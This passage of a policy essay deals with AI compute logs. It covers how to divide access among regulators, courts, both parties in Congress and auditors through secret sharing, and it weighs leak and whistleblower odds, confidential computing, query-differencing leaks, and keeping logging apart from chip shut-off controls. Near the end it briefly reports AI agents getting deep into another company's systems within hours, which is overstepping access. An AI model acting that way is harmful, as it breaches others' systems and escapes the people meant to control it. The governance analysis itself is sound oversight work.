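A president can pressure an AI company without compute logs. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) argues that technology executives already accommodate Trump to protect their business interests, including large government contracts. The Defense Production Act also gives the government broad powers to demand information. Abolishing the log would deprive a determined president of some information, but legislators, judges and the public would lose much more because they have fewer other ways to get it.

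Permanent access is still different from a power to demand records. An official who demands records has to name a target, the process takes time, and the company has a chance to go to court. With a continuous feed, an official could study every lab in private without giving a reason. The objection is therefore strong against sending full logs to the executive branch by default, but much weaker against requiring companies to keep them.

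Logs could also expose misuse by the president. If he ordered a lab to train a model to obey him, the training would use chips, so the lab's log would record it. Legislators drafting a logging law would face pressure to exempt classified work, but a blanket exemption would keep such training out of the log. The log needs to include the government's own workloads, even if very few people can see those entries.

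### Dividing access among several readers

The task force is a poor model for dividing access to the logs. Its members include the vice president and the defence secretary, and it will submit its findings to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times. Two outsiders, David Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, will take part, but both have served Republican presidents. Several influential Republican senators did not hear about the plan before Trump announced it, according to UA.News, citing Politico. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that the initiative lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress.

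Congress could provide a different group of people to read the logs. After the November midterms, Engadget expected the new Democratic majorities to investigate AI companies' conduct, so at least some readers in Congress would have reason to distrust the president's readers. But the rules must also work when one party controls both Congress and the White House, so they must reserve places for the minority party.

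Cryptography can enforce such a division. A method called secret sharing splits the key to an encrypted log into parts, so that a set number of holders must combine their parts before anyone can read it. Imagine five holders: a regulator, a court, legislators from the majority party, legislators from the minority party and an independent auditor. The number required determines how many of them could misuse the log together, and how many could prevent the rest from reading it:

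| Holders required | Smallest group that can read the log alone | Smallest group that can block the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose the president's allies control two of the five parts of the key, the regulator's and the majority's. If reading the log requires four holders, they can't read it alone, but they can stop everyone else from reading it. If it requires two, they can read it alone but can't hide anything from the other three. Neither setting protects against both snooping and concealment, so it would make sense to use different settings for different records. Opening customers' conversations might require four holders, while two would be enough for records of the government's own workloads, or of who used an unreleased model without safeguards.

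Every access to the logs should also be recorded where all five holders can see it. A regulator who opened one lab's records 40 times in a month and its competitors' records twice would have to explain the difference to people outside the administration.

More readers bring more risk of a leak. If each has a 2% chance a year of leaking the log or losing it to a hacker, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with five readers and 33% with 20:

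1 − (1 − 0.02)^20 ≈ 0.33

Foreign intelligence services would want the log because it contains the timing of training runs and the names of people with access to the best models. The readers could reduce the risk of theft by examining a single encrypted copy in a secure room instead of each keeping their own. That would slow them down, which is a serious problem if someone is about to misuse a model, though not for an annual review.

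Extra readers also make it more likely that someone will report an abuse. If each reader independently has a 40% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 78% with three readers and 92% with five. The gain is smaller if the readers think alike or owe their jobs to the same person. Five readers from different institutions may therefore be more likely to expose an abuse than 20 from one department.

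### Auditors and encrypted answers

An independent auditor could let the government check compliance with a rule without seeing the log. The auditor would read the records at the company and report only whether it had complied, along with the evidence for any violation. Under the accord, however, the company chooses and pays its auditor, and the auditor reports to the company's board. A stronger arrangement would draw auditors at random from an approved pool, pay them from a levy on all large developers, and send serious findings to the regulator and both parties in Congress on the same day. An administration could still pressure an audit firm that depended on federal contracts, so the pool would have to exclude firms with large ones.

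Confidential computing could narrow access further. The log would stay encrypted while an approved program calculated an answer, such as whether capabilities research had used less than 20% of a lab's compute. Nobody would need to see the entries. This suits a precise numerical rule but could miss an abuse that nobody anticipated, since the program calculates only what its designers allowed. The method also relies on chip security that Baker and colleagues consider doubtful.

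Careless questions can also defeat the encryption. Suppose an official may ask only for totals and learns that all customers together used 80 million GPU-hours in a month. He then asks for the total excluding one newspaper and gets 79.98 million. The difference, 20,000 GPU-hours, is the newspaper's use. Legislators could prevent this by publishing a fixed list of permitted questions and forbidding any that isolate a single customer.

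### Public summaries

If everyone can see that a lab has moved half its chips into research, an official gains nothing by threatening to reveal it. Public summaries also let voters and journalists ask why the government is investigating one lab and not another with similar figures. But foreign governments can read them too, and the summaries are too coarse to show a small project run by a chief executive or a president.

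Whoever decides what to leave out could hide evidence of misconduct. A company might call it a trade secret, and officials might cite national security. The other readers could challenge a false excuse if they received the full version with a written reason for each deletion. But they would also learn more secrets, which adds to the risk of leaks described above.

### Keeping the log separate from an off switch

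Hardware that records what a chip does could also be designed to disable the chip. Combining the two would make limits easier to enforce, but it would be very dangerous if someone misused the controls. A president could use them to shut down every lab except the one that obeyed him, and a foreign hacker who stole them could shut down the whole industry.

A compute log doesn't need to give officials control over a lab's chips. The lab could send hashes and reports through a one-way link, so that nobody receiving them could send commands to the chips. Officials who found a violation would have to seek a court order or persuade the company to stop. That would give the company a chance to contest a political attack, but it would also give a guilty company time to finish what it was doing.

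The delay could be dangerous in a fast-moving emergency. OpenAI's agents got deep into Hugging Face's systems in under 13 hours, and a judge might not have heard about the attack by then. But the lab's staff can stop a runaway workload much faster than any regulator, and they can have an emergency stop on site without giving the controls to the people who read the log.
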